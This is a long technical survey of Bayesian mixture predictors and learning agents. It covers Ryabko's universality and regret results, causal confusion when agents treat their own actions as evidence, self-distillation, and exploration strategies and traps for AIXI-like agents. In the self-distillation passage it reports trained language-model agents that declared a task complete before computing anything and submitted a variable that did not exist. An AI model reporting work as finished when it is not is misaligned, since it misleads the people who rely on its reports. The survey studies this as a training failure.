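The 2010 proof gives little information about how quickly the mixture becomes good, and it requires a predictor whose average loss goes to zero. If the lowest average loss that a predictor can guarantee is $V$, the same construction guarantees only $2V$. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2016) removes this factor of two by also sorting the sequences by how much better each process does on them than $\rho$. Where a process gives sequences $2^{b}$ times the probability that $\rho$ does, roughly $2^{b}$ processes are enough to cover them. Each has a weight of about $2^{-b}$, but its advantage over $\rho$ makes up for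 the low weight.

Another example is the class of all sequences in which the share of ones converges to 1/3. A coin with bias 1/3 loses 0.918 bits per step on them, and no predictor has a lower worst-case loss. Each process in the class again assigns probability 1 to a single sequence, but a mixture of these processes also achieves 0.918 bits. There are roughly $2^{0.918n}$ sequences of length $n$ with about a third ones, so an equally weighted mixture of one process for each loses about 0.918 bits per step.

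Ryabko's 2020 book contains a version for finite times. For any class and any predictor $\rho$, there is a mixture $\nu$ of processes from the class such that, for every process $\mu$ in the class and every $n$,

$$L_n(\mu,\nu)\le L_n(\mu,\rho)+8\log_2n+O(\log\log n).$$

The main term is 80 bits after 1,000 steps and 159 bits after a million, or 0.08 and 0.00016 bits per step. The per-step figures are small, but the totals are large compared with the 10 to 20 bits that Laplace's rule loses, so the bound is of little use for simple classes.

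Ryabko also proves that no constant can replace the logarithm in general. He takes the class of sequences that contain only zeros from some point on, and compares mixtures over this class with the predictor that gives each symbol probability 1/2. A mixture's weights add up to 1, so the total weight of the sequences that have not yet become all zeros by step $n$ goes to zero as $n$ grows. These sequences have about $2^n$ different beginnings, and the mixture gives at least one of them a probability far below the $2^{-n}$ that the other predictor gives it. The difference in loss grows without limit, though it may grow very slowly. Nobody has closed the gap between this result and the upper bound.

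The theorem narrows the search for a predictor but does not provide one, because its proof selects members of the class using a predictor that already works.

### Starting weights can decide the outcome

Under total variation, any positive starting weights work if the list of members is right, but under average KL divergence, the choice of weights can determine whether the mixture succeeds. In Ryabko's example, the true sequence is all zeros, and member $k$ predicts $k$ zeros followed by ones forever. Each member $k$ is therefore right for the first $k$ steps and wrong at every later step.

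After 100 zeros, only the members from the 100th onwards are still possible. If the weights are proportional to $1/k^2$, those members started with a total weight of about 0.0061, so the mixture has lost 7.4 bits. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they started with a total of $2^{-99}$, and the mixture has lost 99 bits. After a million zeros, the losses are about 21 bits and 999,999 bits.

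The difference comes from the probability each mixture assigns to a one. With weights $1/k^2$, that probability is about 1/100 after 100 zeros and continues to fall with more zeros. With halving weights, the next member in line always has as much weight as all the later ones together, so the probability stays at 1/2 after any number of zeros.

A builder with a long list should therefore let the weights fall slowly. With weights proportional to $1/k^2$, the millionth member can be at most 41 bits ahead of the mixture, compared with a million bits if the weights halve at each step. Giving obvious limiting cases their own weight also helps. In this example, an extra member that always predicts zeros, with weight 1/100, would limit the total loss to 6.6 bits for either choice of the other weights.

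Bad weights can do more harm when an agent acts on the forecasts, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes and may never correct a wrong forecast about actions it doesn't take. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes earlier results by Leike, Hutter and Orseau in which some choices of weights over the computable environments prevent AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour.

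### When the truth lies outside the class

A builder who doubts that the true process belongs to the class can settle for a predictor that does about as well as the best process in the class, whatever produces the data. The predictor's extra loss compared with that process is its *regret*. Ryabko's *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction Problem* (2010) treats this weaker goal and the original one as questions about the same set of processes, used either as possible sources of the data or as a standard of comparison. Most work on the weaker goal belongs to *prediction with expert advice*, in which a forecaster combines the predictions of a set of experts, giving each expert a weight that falls exponentially with its past losses.

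For a countable class, a mixture meets this goal too. Its regret compared with member $k$ is at most $\log_2(1/w_k)$ bits on every sequence.

This can fail for uncountable classes. In *Things Bayes can't do*, Ryabko (2016) constructs a class for which every mixture has about twice the best attainable loss on some sequences. The observations can be 0, 1 or 2. For each sequence of zeros and ones in which about a third of the symbols are ones, the class contains one corresponding process. As long as the data match the sequence, the process assigns probability 1/3 to a one and 2/3 to a zero. After the first mismatch, it predicts 2 forever.

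Suppose the data are one of these sequences. The process tied to it loses 0.918 bits per step, and so does a coin with bias 1/3, which is not in the class. In a mixture, every process tied to another sequence drops out at its first mismatch, so after $n$ steps only the processes tied to sequences that begin the same way still have weight. There are about $2^{0.918n}$ possible beginnings of length $n$, so for a typical one this weight is at most about $2^{-0.918n}$, which adds another 0.918 bits per step. The mixture therefore loses 1.84 bits per step, more than the 1.58 bits lost by giving each of the three symbols probability 1/3. Including that uniform guess in the mixture would reduce the loss, but only to a level still well above 0.918.

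Changing the weights does not help, because they must be divided among uncountably many processes. Ryabko argues that other general ways of combining predictors, including those used with expert advice, fail on the same example. Each process in the class already gives its own sequence so little probability that any further reduction by the combined predictor would be too much.

The class is artificial, since nobody would tie a forecast to a single sequence and abandon it at the first mismatch. For a more natural class, the finite-memory processes, Ryabko proves that a mixture over the whole class has an average regret that goes to zero on any data. But he knows of no general test for whether a mixture can match the best process in an uncountable class, so anyone relying on a mixture to do so has to check each class separately.

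### Enlarging the class

Ryabko advises making the class large enough to contain the true process, even if the lowest loss that can be guaranteed no longer goes to zero. By his theorem, some mixture then achieves that loss, whereas if the true process is outside the class, every mixture may be far from the best. In practice, the builder models the parts of the environment they understand and allows the rest to be arbitrary. For the arbitrary part, a good choice is to give every outcome the same probability.

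This approach suits the web shop from an earlier example, whose reference numbers are random. The builder can allow any sequence of digits and assume only that the word for whether an item is in stock follows some finite-memory rule. A predictor that gives each digit probability 1/10 and uses a mixture over memory lengths for the word will always lose 26.6 bits on every reference number, but its average extra loss on the words still goes to zero. Ryabko gives similar examples in which only the large movements of a price are predictable, or only what happens after rain.

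Building this separation into the predictor is safer than expecting a general mixture to find it. If a guarantee allows a fixed loss at every step, that loss could fall on the part that matters. Ryabko mentions work on whether Bayesian predictors can fail in this way on predictable parts of a sequence.

If the original assumptions were right, enlarging the class can leave the forecasts almost as good as before. For binary observations, a builder can give 99% of the weight to the original mixture and 1% to a predictor that always forecasts 1/2. The new mixture's total loss is then at most 0.015 bits more than the original's, and it never exceeds n + 6.6 bits over n steps. Deciding what to include in the larger class is harder, as Ryabko acknowledges.

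Ryabko also studies a compromise he calls the *middle case*. Here the true process may lie outside the class, but the builder assumes that at least one process in the class predicts it with an average loss that goes to zero. If some predictor succeeds on all such processes, so does a mixture of countably many processes from the class. This theorem covers only the long run, and he leaves a finite-time version as an open problem.

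| Class | True process in the class | Some process in the class predicts the true one well | Any data, compared with the best process in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-memory processes | A mixture succeeds | A mixture succeeds | A mixture succeeds |
| Processes tied to single sequences | A mixture succeeds | A mixture succeeds | A predictor succeeds, but no mixture does |
| Stationary processes | A mixture succeeds | No predictor succeeds | No predictor succeeds |

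Stationary processes fail in the middle case because every sequence has a stationary process that predicts it well. To construct one for $x_1,x_2,\ldots$, Ryabko uses a hidden counter. The counter moves from $j$ to $j+1$ with probability $j^2/(j+1)^2$ and otherwise returns to 1, and the process outputs $x_j$ whenever the counter is at $j$. The process is stationary if the counter's starting position is drawn from its long-run distribution, which puts it at 1 about 61% of the time. It then gives the first $n$ symbols a probability of at least $0.61/n^2$, so its loss on them is at most $2\log_2n+0.72$ bits, or 21 bits for the first 1,000. A predictor that succeeded whenever some stationary process does would therefore have to succeed on every sequence, which is impossible.

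## Treating the agent's own actions as inputs, not evidence

In the mixtures of the previous section, the agent's policy did not affect the weights because it contributed the same factors under every response rule. This no longer holds if the predictor learned from records of someone else's behaviour. People act on what they know, so their actions are evidence about facts that the records may leave out. An agent that uses such a predictor to choose its actions does not know those facts, but the predictor still treats the agent's actions as evidence of them.

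### An expert who knows where the prize is

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the error with an example of two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The records contain the expert's choice and the contents of the box, but not what the expert knew.

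Half the records therefore read "box 1, prize" and the other half "box 2, prize". A predictor trained on them correctly assigns probability 1/2 to each box as the expert's next choice, and probability 1 to a prize once the expert has chosen.

Suppose an agent chooses a box by sampling from the first forecast, which is equivalent to tossing a fair coin. Whichever box it picks, the predictor gives a prize probability 1, but the true chance is 1/2. Half the time the agent finds a frog, which the predictor gave probability 0, so the log loss is infinite. More records of the expert would not help, because the predictor already matches them perfectly.

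The error is smaller when the expert is less reliable. If the expert opens the right box 90% of the time, the predictor assigns probability 0.9 to the prize being in the box that the agent chooses at random. Its average log loss is then 1.74 bits, compared with 1 bit for a forecast of 1/2.

### The factor to drop

Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize, $a$ the box that the agent opens and $o$ what it finds there. Ortega and colleagues compare two ways to update the probability of $\theta$. The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to", with a scale that makes the probabilities of the two boxes add up to 1:

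$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(a\mid\theta)\cdot P(\theta)\cdot P(o\mid\theta,a)\qquad\qquad P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\cdot P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The left formula *conditions* on the action, which is correct for someone watching the expert. The right formula treats the action as an *intervention*, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which is correct for an agent that chose the action without knowing $\theta$. They differ only in the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that the expert would take this action given the hidden fact.

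Suppose the agent has picked box 1 but not yet looked inside, so there are no factors for $o$. With the perfect expert, $P(a\mid\theta)$ is 1 if the prize is in box 1 and 0 if it is in box 2. The left formula gives box 1 probability 1, while the right formula leaves it at 1/2. If the agent then finds a frog, the right formula moves all the probability to box 2. The left formula fails because it already gave box 2 probability 0 and the frog rules out box 1.

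The same distinction applies outside games. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a farmer's sprinkler that runs more in some seasons than in others. Suppose that dry and wet seasons are equally long, and that the sprinkler is on during 90% of dry days and 10% of wet ones. A visitor who sees it running can infer that the season is dry with probability 0.9, but a farmer who has just switched it on to test it learns nothing about the season from seeing it run. The paper's general rule is to write the joint probability as a product with one factor for each variable given its causes, then delete the factors for the variables that someone has set.

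To apply the rule, one has to know which facts came before the action. If an assistant put the prize into whichever box the agent chose, the choice would determine where the prize was, and a forecast of 1 would be correct. (Some agents deliberately treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do, which a later section discusses.)

Ortega and colleagues point out that control theory and reinforcement learning normally avoid the error because they assign no probabilities to the agent's actions. The action only selects which probabilities apply to the next observation, as in the response rules of the previous sections. The error arises in models that learn to predict whole records of interaction, including the actions, and then generate their own actions. Language models are the most prominent example.

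### Many rounds and Thompson sampling

Over many rounds, the agent conditions on all its observations and treats all its past actions as interventions. If the hidden fact stays the same throughout, its probability after $t$ rounds is proportional to

$$P(\theta)\,\prod_{k=1}^{t}P(o_k\mid\theta,\,a_1o_1\ldots a_k).$$

These are the weights of a mixture of response rules, one for each value of $\theta$. The past actions still appear as inputs, since they affect what the agent observes, but their probabilities do not.

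To choose its next action, the agent averages what the expert would do for each value of $\theta$, using these weights. It can get the same result by *Thompson sampling*, which means drawing one value of $\theta$ at random according to the weights and doing what the expert would do if that value were true. Sampling is usually easier to compute than the average, and Ortega and colleagues note that the agent's behaviour converges to the expert's under broad conditions.

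They illustrate the difference with a five-lever slot machine. The best lever pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which lever is best but pulls it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. An agent that treats its own pulls as the expert's multiplies the odds that the chosen lever is best, compared with any other, by $0.6/0.1=6$ on every pull. A payout multiplies these odds by a further 3, and a failure divides them by 3. So even a failed pull doubles the odds that the chosen lever is best.

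| Result of pulling one lever | Probability that it is the best, with pulls as evidence | Probability that it is the best, with pulls as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet pulled | 20% | 20% |
| One payout | 82% | 43% |
| One failure | 33% | 8% |
| Five failures in a row | 89% | 0.1% |

Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times for 20 rounds. When the agent treated its own pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong lever in two of the three runs. In one of these, it pulled the same wrong lever in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it received only five payouts. When the agent treated its pulls as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of every run.

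### When the error vanishes

The two formulas agree if $P(a\mid\theta)$ is the same for every hidden fact that is still possible. This happens when the agent can see everything the expert acts on. If the right box had a visible label, for example, the agent could simply copy the expert. It also happens when the actions in the records did not depend on hidden facts. If a coin toss decided whether to pull a lever, the pulls carry no information about the wiring, so a predictor can learn from those records without this error.

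The error also becomes negligible if the observations soon reveal the task. For example, a driving agent's camera image may show almost everything that determines a good driver's next move. The risk is greatest when observations are ambiguous and the agent has no way to gather more. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a language model that guesses "Maxwell" as the author of a research paper. People who name a paper's author usually know who it is, so the model may continue as if the guess were established.

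### Training with factual and counterfactual targets

A neural network that forecasts the next symbol has no separate factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ that a programmer could delete. Ortega and colleagues therefore change the training instead. They train the network on many tasks, with an expert available throughout:

1. Draw a task at random and tell the expert the hidden fact, but not the agent.
2. Let the network forecast the expert's next action, and sample the agent's action from this forecast.
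3. Ask the expert what it would have done at this point. The network's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the expert's answer. This answer is the *counterfactual* target, because nobody carries it out.
4. Discard the expert's answer, add the agent's own action to the history and let the environment respond to it.
5. Let the network forecast the response, with log loss on what actually happens. This is the *factual* target.

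In the prize-or-frog game, the agent now opens boxes at random during training and finds a prize half the time, so the network learns to forecast a prize with probability 1/2. If the agent gets a second try after finding a frog, the expert always names the other box, and the network learns to switch boxes.

The method works because the agent's actions during training depend only on its history, not on $\theta$, so their probabilities cancel, as they do in a mixture of response rules. Ortega and colleagues prove that a flexible enough network has the lowest loss when its forecasts treat all past actions as interventions.

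Recordings of an expert cannot replace the expert. If the recorded expert opened box 1 and the agent picks box 2, the recording does not show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened box 2 would bring back the error, because the prize was in box 2 in that recording. Even an unlimited supply of recordings would not solve this. Ortega and colleagues leave the problem open, but say that any solution needs assumptions about the hidden facts.

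### Retraining on the agent's own experience

Douglas and colleagues show that an agent can also correct the error without an expert, by retraining on the results of its own actions. They tested this on a padlock with 15 switches. The correct positions of the first ten switches were always the same, but those of the last five changed from game to game. The experts in the training data knew the full code, so they never set a switch wrongly. A small network trained on their games therefore learned that the lock opens soon after someone moves the last switches, and it predicted the same for its own guesses.

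Douglas and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the network's forecast that the lock would open and the true probability. After the network trained further on its own games, labelled with their real results, the divergence fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of games in which it found the code hardly changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the retraining corrected the forecasts but gave the network no knowledge of the hidden digits. The expert games were still useful, because a network that learned only from random play found the code in 0.05% of games.

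They also describe a related error that can occur without any hidden fact about the environment. One way to turn a predictor into an agent is to have it predict the next move of a player who goes on to win. Suppose a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first move wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because most of them choose a heart later. Only a third of the winners therefore started with a diamond. An agent that imitates these winners also starts with a diamond a third of the time, even though it would always win if it did, because it would then choose two more diamonds.

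Here the predictor is wrong about who will make the later moves. Retraining on the agent's own wins corrects this as well. The agent wins every game it starts with a diamond and half of those it starts with a heart, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond on the first move. The probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and so on towards 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to an optimal policy in any finite game of this kind if the agent sees the full state and the starting policy gives every action some probability.

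### Evidence from language models

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote using knowledge the text does not contain, so one would expect them to treat their own actions as evidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) come close to testing this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again, either showing its first answer or replacing it with "xx". The first answer adds no information, since the model produced it from the same question. When the model received no further advice, its confidence in its first choice almost exactly matched an ideal reasoner's if the answer was hidden, but was 0.21 too high if the answer was visible.

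In an easy task about even numbers, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible, so it was not simply copying what it saw. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when they could see them. These results fit the idea that the models treat a visible answer as coming from someone who had reasons for it, but a learned preference for consistency could produce the same results.

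Past mistakes can have a similar effect. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total over many turns. They then edited the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models handled long records better, but the errors still affected even those with over 200 billion parameters. A transcript full of mistakes is good evidence that its author makes mistakes, so a model that continues it in the most likely way will make more. The effect depends on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models could keep an explicit count that only rose by one, whereas the same family of models failed at Sinha and colleagues' running total.

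Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations: the training rewards success instead of a likely continuation, and the models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. The second has some support, because removing older turns from the record also helped models that did not reason first. The improvement therefore does not prove that training teaches a model to treat its actions as interventions.

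The effect may also occur in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read failed attempts by language-model agents and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on a simulated web shop and 48% on household tasks resembled this effect. These are rough estimates, because it is often unclear which step in such a task was wrong. Neither Sinha's group nor Kumaran's tested whether a model's own action changes its forecast of a hidden fact that influenced the people in its training data. For full-size language models, that part of the argument still rests on theory and small networks like the one in the padlock game.

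### Teachers who know too much

A popular way to train language-model agents closely resembles counterfactual teaching. As *Leaky Students* (2026) describes it, a student model produces its own attempt at a task, and at each step a teacher model that also sees a reference answer provides target probabilities for the next piece of text. In *self-distillation*, the teacher is the same model with the reference answer added to its prompt.

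*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents trained this way behave as if they had the extra information. In one task, the agent had to find the most frequent artist among a user's music recommendations. The teacher, which had been given the place to look in its prompt, finished in two steps. The trained student also took two steps, but it looked in the wrong place, declared the task complete before computing anything and submitted a variable that did not exist. In the worst case, the trained agents did worse than the untrained model.

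Ortega and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out. It guarantees correct forecasts and faithful imitation of the expert, but an expert who already knows the hidden fact has no reason to look for it. Suppose the agent could look through a keyhole before opening a box. The expert never looks, so a perfect imitator would not look either. It would correctly forecast a prize with probability 1/2 and open a box at random, even though looking through the keyhole would have revealed where the prize was.

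*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, concludes that a teacher's extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives, and harmful otherwise. In its example of a safe case, one driving agent learns with access to the exact layout of the scene, then teaches a second agent that sees only camera images, which also show the layout. When the student cannot recover the information, the harm may appear late. *DOPD* (2026) found that giving such information only to the teacher led to modest gains early in training, followed by a decline.

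Su and colleagues propose giving the hint to the student instead. When most attempts at a task fail, another model writes a short instruction, and the student tries again with the instruction in its prompt. Training then rewards successful attempts, and the student never has to match a better-informed teacher. In tests of app use and software repair with three student models, this raised the average score by 7% to 58% relative to ordinary reinforcement learning, and the trained agents no longer needed the instructions. In most successful attempts, the instruction strongly influenced only one step, so the student could learn the remaining steps as its own.

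### Leaving the actions in the predicted sequence

A builder could instead predict actions and observations together as one sequence, without marking which is which. The members of the mixture then forecast actions too, and these forecasts affect their weights.

This can lead to the wrong response rule. Suppose a light comes on with probability 0.55 whatever the agent does, and the agent always pulls the lever. The first member of a mixture assigns probability 0.9 to a pull and 0.9 to the light coming on after it. The second assigns only 0.1 to a pull but gives the light its correct probability. Each pull adds 3.17 bits of evidence for the first member, while the light adds only 0.59 bits on average for the second, so the mixture's probability for the light approaches 0.9. Adding a third member with the first's probability for pulls and the second's for the light solves the problem. Even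 with a starting weight of 1/1,000, it overtakes the first member after about 15 pulls on average.

Solomonoff's mixture contains every computable combination of policy and response, so it can make this correction for any computable policy. But the actions may not follow a computable law, for example if the agent choosing them uses Solomonoff's mixture itself. The usual guarantee then does not apply, because it requires the whole sequence to follow a computable law.

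In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) ask whether the mixture can still learn the predictable part of the sequence. In their simplest example, the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary and each even-numbered bit copies the one before it, like a light that is on exactly when the agent presses a switch. They were mainly interested in classification, where images can arrive in any order and only their labels need to follow a rule.

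The answer depends on whether the mixture's probabilities are normalised. Some programs in the mixture print the beginning of a sequence and then stop or run forever without printing more. Their weight counts towards neither 0 nor 1 as the next bit, so the two probabilities add up to less than 1. Solomonoff's *normalised* version divides both by their sum. For example, if the original probabilities are 0.02 and 0.18, the normalised ones are 0.1 and 0.9.

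Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised version learns every such regularity. Suppose a computable rule takes each beginning of the sequence and either predicts the next bit or makes no prediction. If it makes infinitely many predictions on the actual sequence and all are correct, the normalised probability of the predicted bits converges to 1, however irregular the other bits are. The proof changes each program that contradicts the rule so that it stops at its first wrong bit. The changed program prints only a finite string, so it must also encode where to stop. By an earlier theorem, such programs make up a vanishing share of the total weight of programs whose output begins with the same string.

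Without normalisation, the mixture can fail even on the copied bits. Lattimore and colleagues choose the arbitrary bits so that a substantial share of the weight repeatedly belongs to programs that print nothing more. The probability of the correct copy therefore does not converge to 1, although it stays above a fixed positive number.

The theorem covers only rules that are always right, so it does not apply to a lever that turns on a light with probability 0.9. It also gives no rate of convergence. Lattimore and colleagues list both as open problems. A mixture of response rules that takes the actions as inputs has neither limitation, because its guarantee also covers random responses and any sequence of actions. A builder who knows which symbols are actions should therefore use them as inputs.

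## Gathering evidence about actions not yet taken

A mixture of response rules learns only from the actions the agent takes. If the agent always does the same thing, the mixture's forecasts can be perfect for everything the agent observes and badly wrong about what it would observe if it did anything else.

### Weights that never move

Suppose two rules for the lever agree that the light comes on with probability 0.9 after a pull. Under rule C the light never comes on when the agent rests, and under rule D it always does. Rule C starts with weight 0.99 and rule D with 0.01, and the agent pulls at every step. After $n$ pulls, the ratio of the weights is

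$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\cdot\prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\nu_D(x_k\mid\text{pull})}{\nu_C(x_k\mid\text{pull})}=\frac{0.01}{0.99},$$

because both rules give every observation the same probability. After a million pulls, the mixture still gives the light a probability of 0.01 if the agent rests. If rule D is true, the correct figure is 1. The log loss gives no warning, since on the observations the agent received, the mixture lost exactly as much as rule D.

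By an earlier result, a mixture of countably many response rules succeeds even under total variation when the policy is fixed. Its forecasts of everything that will happen if the agent keeps to its policy therefore converge to the truth. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, prove a version of this for every policy. They also show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in the forecast of future reward is at most the total variation.

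Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, cite a theorem from Hutter's 2005 book showing that AIXI learns the value of its own behaviour, but they add that it generally does not learn the value of actions it never takes.

Occasional exploration helps only if it continues. An agent that rests with probability $1/t^2$ at step $t$ rests fewer than two times on average, however long it runs. With probability $1/t$, it rests about 14 times on average in the first million steps and keeps resting occasionally, indefinitely.

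### How the best forecast can keep an agent wrong

Suppose each light is worth a reward of 1. An agent that takes the action with the better forecast always pulls, and if rule D is true, it loses 0.1 per step forever.

A more careful agent also considers what it could learn from resting. Resting once lowers its expected reward at that step by 0.89. With probability 0.01, the agent learns that rule D is true, which lets it earn 0.1 more at every later step, so resting adds an expected 0.001 per later step. The gain exceeds the loss only if more than 890 later steps count. If the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, all later steps together count as much as 99 undiscounted ones, so it pulls. Pulling leaves the weights unchanged, so the same calculation leads the agent to pull at every later step.

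This agent is *Bayes-optimal*, meaning that no policy has a higher expected reward under its starting weights. Even so, if rule D is true, the agent never learns that it is. The same happens with any starting weight for rule D below about 8%.

AIXI has the same problem on a larger scale. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if its expected future reward converges to the best it could still obtain from its current situation. Leike and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 and 2013 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. They explain that an agent that discounts future rewards has to start exploiting what it knows before it has explored enough to overcome its starting weights.

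Leike and Hutter then show how bad those weights can be. Take any computable policy $\pi$, however poor, and let $\xi$ be a mixture over all computable environments. They construct an environment $\nu$ that behaves like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts make the same forecasts, so the share of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is about 99% when $\varepsilon=0.01$. Deviating from $\pi$ then has an expected value of at most 0.0099, so AIXI follows $\pi$ whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. In one of their examples, $\pi$ guesses only every third bit of a sequence correctly. AIXI does the same and earns less than an agent that guesses at random.

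The same weights would hardly affect a passive forecaster. The new mixture still contains $\xi$ with weight 0.005, so its total log loss exceeds $\xi$'s by at most about 7.6 bits. A passive forecaster gets evidence against $\nu$ whatever it predicts, but AIXI would have to deviate to get any.

Leike and Hutter agree with the objection that such weights are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of natural ones. Preferring weights that a short program can describe doesn't solve the problem, because program length depends on the programming language, which must also be chosen. The construction also works beyond AIXI. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends it to classes that do not contain the mixture, by pairing each environment with a copy that punishes deviations.

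### Three ways to explore

One remedy is to plan exploration separately from the pursuit of reward. Tor Lattimore's 2013 agent BayesExp has phases in which it chooses actions for the information it expects to gain. In the lever example, resting yields an average of 0.08 bits of information about which rule is true and pulling yields none, so the agent rests during these phases.

Thompson sampling draws one rule at random according to the current weights and acts on it, so it reaches the same test by chance. Leike and colleagues have the agent follow each drawn rule for an *effective horizon*, which is long enough to contain nearly all of the discounted future. With a discount of 0.99, the first 299 steps contain 95% of it. The agent draws rule D once in 100 draws on average. If rule C is true, the agent then stays in the dark for the whole horizon, even though the first dark rest has already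 refuted rule D.

An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable rule that the evidence still allows, so it rests immediately, no matter how small the weight of rule D.

| Method | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | The shortfall, averaged over time, goes to zero with probability one if the effective horizon grows more slowly than time | Explores even where it expects great harm |
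| Thompson sampling | The expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment of a countable class | May try many options that are not worth testing |
| Optimism | Asymptotic optimality in suitable classes | Tests favourable possibilities however unlikely they are |

The first two guarantees both allow bad mistakes to continue forever. For BayesExp, the share of time it spends on them must shrink to zero, while for Thompson sampling, their probability must. Neither guarantee bounds how quickly this happens.

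Leike and colleagues show that their version of Thompson sampling cannot meet the stricter standard, under which the shortfall itself goes to zero with probability one. In their example, a better route might open after any number of steps, or never, so the agent has to keep checking for it. Each failed check reduces its future reward by a fixed share.

Exploration can lose more reward than it gains over a short run. Suppose there are 101 levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.995, one of the other hundred gives 1, and the rest give nothing. A Bayes-optimal agent with a discount of 0.99 stays with the first lever and, over 100 steps, loses 0.5 in reward compared with always pulling the best lever. Thompson sampling tries about 50 of the others before it finds the best one, and loses about 50. The Bayes-optimal agent may therefore be the better choice for a system that will run only for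 a short time, provided its starting weights are sensible.

The methods also differ in what the agent learns. BayesExp explores the class completely, so its forecasts become accurate even for policies it does not follow. Thompson sampling explores only what would be optimal under some plausible rule, and in some classes it never learns the rest. BayesExp's more thorough exploration is also useful if the agent's tasks may change later.

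### Traps

All of these methods assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose it must choose between two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever and the other to no reward ever again, and nothing indicates which is which. An agent that opens the left door with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $p$ per step if the left door is the good one and $1-p$ if it is the bad one. The smaller of these is at most 1/2, so no learner can do well in both cases, whereas an agent that knew which door was good would get 1 per step in either case.

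Prediction is easy here, since the first reward shows which version is true and a mixture of the two therefore loses at most 1 bit in total. But the agent can only learn which version is true by making an irreversible choice. That choice can lead it into a *trap*, a situation from which it can no longer regain the best achievable reward.

Asymptotic optimality is a poor criterion for environments with traps. Once an agent is in a trap, every action is equally useless, so whatever it does there counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues point out that an asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore the traps, since any of them might hide a large reward.

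In a variant with one door, the agent can stay in a corridor for a reward of 0.6 per step or open the door, which leads to a permanent reward of either 1 or 0. If the reward behind the door is 1, an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually open it. The agent observes the same things in both versions until it opens the door, so it also opens the door when the reward is 0. This holds even if it gives that version a probability of 99%. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same weights would stay in the corridor, which seems the better decision. Leike and Hutter therefore doubt that even the weaker standard that BayesExp meets is a good one, since the agent must take actions that it knows will probably lose a lot of reward or be dangerous.

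### Environments that allow recovery

Since no learner can cope with every trap, Ryabko and Hutter looked for conditions on the environment under which learning is possible. They measured success by the long-run average reward.

The first condition is that the environment is *recoverable*, meaning that after any finite series of actions, some policy can still reach the same long-run average reward as a policy that was optimal from the start. The long-run average here is the upper limit of the average reward, since the average may never settle. For any countable class of recoverable environments, there is a single policy whose average reward infinitely often comes arbitrarily close to the best possible in each environment, though it may drop in between.

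To prevent this, the agent must also be able to recover quickly. Ryabko and Hutter compare someone who acted arbitrarily for $k$ steps and then learned what the environment was with someone who acted optimally throughout. Let $r^*$ be the total reward of a continuously optimal policy over the next $n$ steps, and $r^p$ the total for a policy $p$ that takes over after the $k$ arbitrary steps. The environment is *value-stable* if for every history there is a policy $p$ with

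$$\mathbf P\bigl(r^*-r^p>d(k,\varepsilon)+n\varepsilon\mid\text{history}\bigr)\le\varphi(n,\varepsilon).$$

For every fixed $\varepsilon$, the loss $d(k,\varepsilon)$ must grow more slowly than $k$, and the probabilities $\varphi(n,\varepsilon)$ must have a finite sum over $n$. Neither may depend on what happened in the first $k$ steps. Apart from the small allowance $n\varepsilon$, the latecomer's loss is therefore a fraction of $k$ that tends to zero as $k$ grows.

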